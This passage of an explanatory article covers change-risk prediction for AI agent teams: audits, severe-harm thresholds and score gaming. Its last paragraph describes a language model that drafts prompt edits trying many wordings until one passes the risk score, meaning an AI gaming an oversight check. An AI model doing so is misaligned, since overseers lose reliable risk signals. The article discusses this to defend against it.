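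Prati and de Faria suggest replacing missing labels with the predictor's own probabilities, so that an unlabelled change with a 2% risk counts as 0.02 of a regression. In their experiments, this recovered the true recall in some real settings but only partly corrected precision. The method relies on good calibration. If the predictor wrongly gives a certain kind of edit almost no risk, those edits will add almost nothing to the estimate of missed regressions.

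### Testing a random share of low-scored changes

A better remedy is to pick some unflagged changes at random and test them as thoroughly as the flagged ones. If the invented team audits 10% of its 1,600 unflagged changes, it has to test 160 more changes a year. This adds about 2 million runs, a 40% increase over testing only the flagged changes. The audit would detect about one real regression and raise about eight false alarms, so the team would also have to retest any change that appeared to cause a regression.

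One regression is too few to measure how many the predictor misses. The estimate would be about 12 a year, but the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to about 70. The audit is more useful for detecting a serious failure. If a new base model made the unflagged changes five times as risky, they would contain 60 regressions a year, and the audit would find about five of them.

The team can get more from the same 160 tests by concentrating them where regressions are most likely. For example, it could test 80 of the 400 changes just below the threshold and 80 of the other 1,200. Each audited change gets a weight of 1/a, where a is its chance of selection, so a regression in the first group counts as 5 and one in the second counts as 15. The team can use the same weights when it retrains the predictor. It has to select changes at random within each group, because developers who choose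 which changes to audit will tend to choose the ones they already suspect.

The log should also record why each change was tested and how many runs it received. Otherwise nobody can later tell whether a change passed a full test or only a quick check.

### Rare but serious harm

The threshold c/(dL) falls as the possible loss rises, so a change with a low score can still be worth testing if it could cause serious harm. Suppose a prompt edit has a 10% chance of making the shop's agent too agreeable, which would cost $10,000, and a new permission has a 0.5% chance of leading the agent to delete customers' accounts, which would cost $1 million. The expected loss is $1,000 for the edit and $5,000 for the permission, so the permission deserves more attention even though its score is a twentieth of the edit's.

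If a $200 test detects 80% of regressions, the threshold for the permission is 0.025%. But trial runs often miss rare failures. If the test detects only 5% of the regressions that lead to deleted accounts, the threshold rises to 0.4%, and the test is barely worthwhile. The team would probably gain more by requiring approval for deletions or making them reversible.

A single score for any kind of regression hides these differences. The team could train a separate predictor for each kind of harm, but the serious kinds usually have the fewest examples. It is simpler to set rules that apply whatever the score. RADAR, for example, never automatically approves changes to code covered by US financial-reporting rules. An AI team could similarly require a full review whenever a change gives an agent a new action that it can't undo.

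How much harm a failure does also depends on when it happens. Meta holds back more changes when many people are using its services. At weekends, when fewer engineers are available to fix faults, it holds back the riskiest 5%. According to *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026), the same score can lead to a warning, an extra review or a block, and teams can adjust the threshold based on how often their product has outages.

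### Lowering the score without lowering the risk

Developers who know that a high score means extra work have a reason to lower it. If the predictor uses the size of a change, the easiest way to do this is to split the change into pieces. Suppose a 400-word edit has a score of 8%, the threshold is 5%, and each halving of the size lowers the log-odds by 0.7. If the developer submits four 100-word edits instead, each scores 2.1% and none is flagged. The chance that at least one of them causes a safety regression is still about 8% if their risks are independent.

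Splitting an edit can also make its harm harder for later tests to detect. If the whole edit raises misbehaviour from 1.0% to 1.5% of runs, each quarter of the edit might raise it by only about 0.125 percentage points, far too little for 6,100 runs to detect reliably. The team can prevent both problems by regularly scoring and testing the total difference between the current version and the last one that passed a full test. This also helps when developers split their work for good reasons, as they often do.

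In Meta's randomised trial, the extra reviewer and warning raised the share of changes whose final version scored below the threshold by 9.6%. Paraspatki and colleagues see this as a sign of lower risk, but acknowledge that the score is a model's output, not an observed outcome. They add that authors often rework their changes to get below the threshold and avoid the extra review. Some of this rework probably removed real faults, but some may have only lowered the score. Comparing outages among reworked changes and others with similar final scores would help to distinguish these effects.

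A badly chosen feature can reward the wrong behaviour even if nobody means to cheat. Mockus and colleagues found that code changes with more reviewers and better test coverage were more likely to cause outages, probably because engineers already took extra care with code they considered dangerous. If the score had used these features, a developer could have lowered it by asking fewer people to review a change. Meta therefore looked for other features that predicted outages about as well but encouraged sensible behaviour.

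AI teams should expect similar problems with any feature that developers fill in themselves. If "rephrasing" lowers the score and "new instruction" raises it, developers will label more of their edits as rephrasings. A language model that drafts prompt edits and has access to the score could try dozens of wordings until one passes. Teams can make this harder by computing features directly from the text and limiting how often anyone can request a score. Random audits also help because changes with low scores can still be selected.
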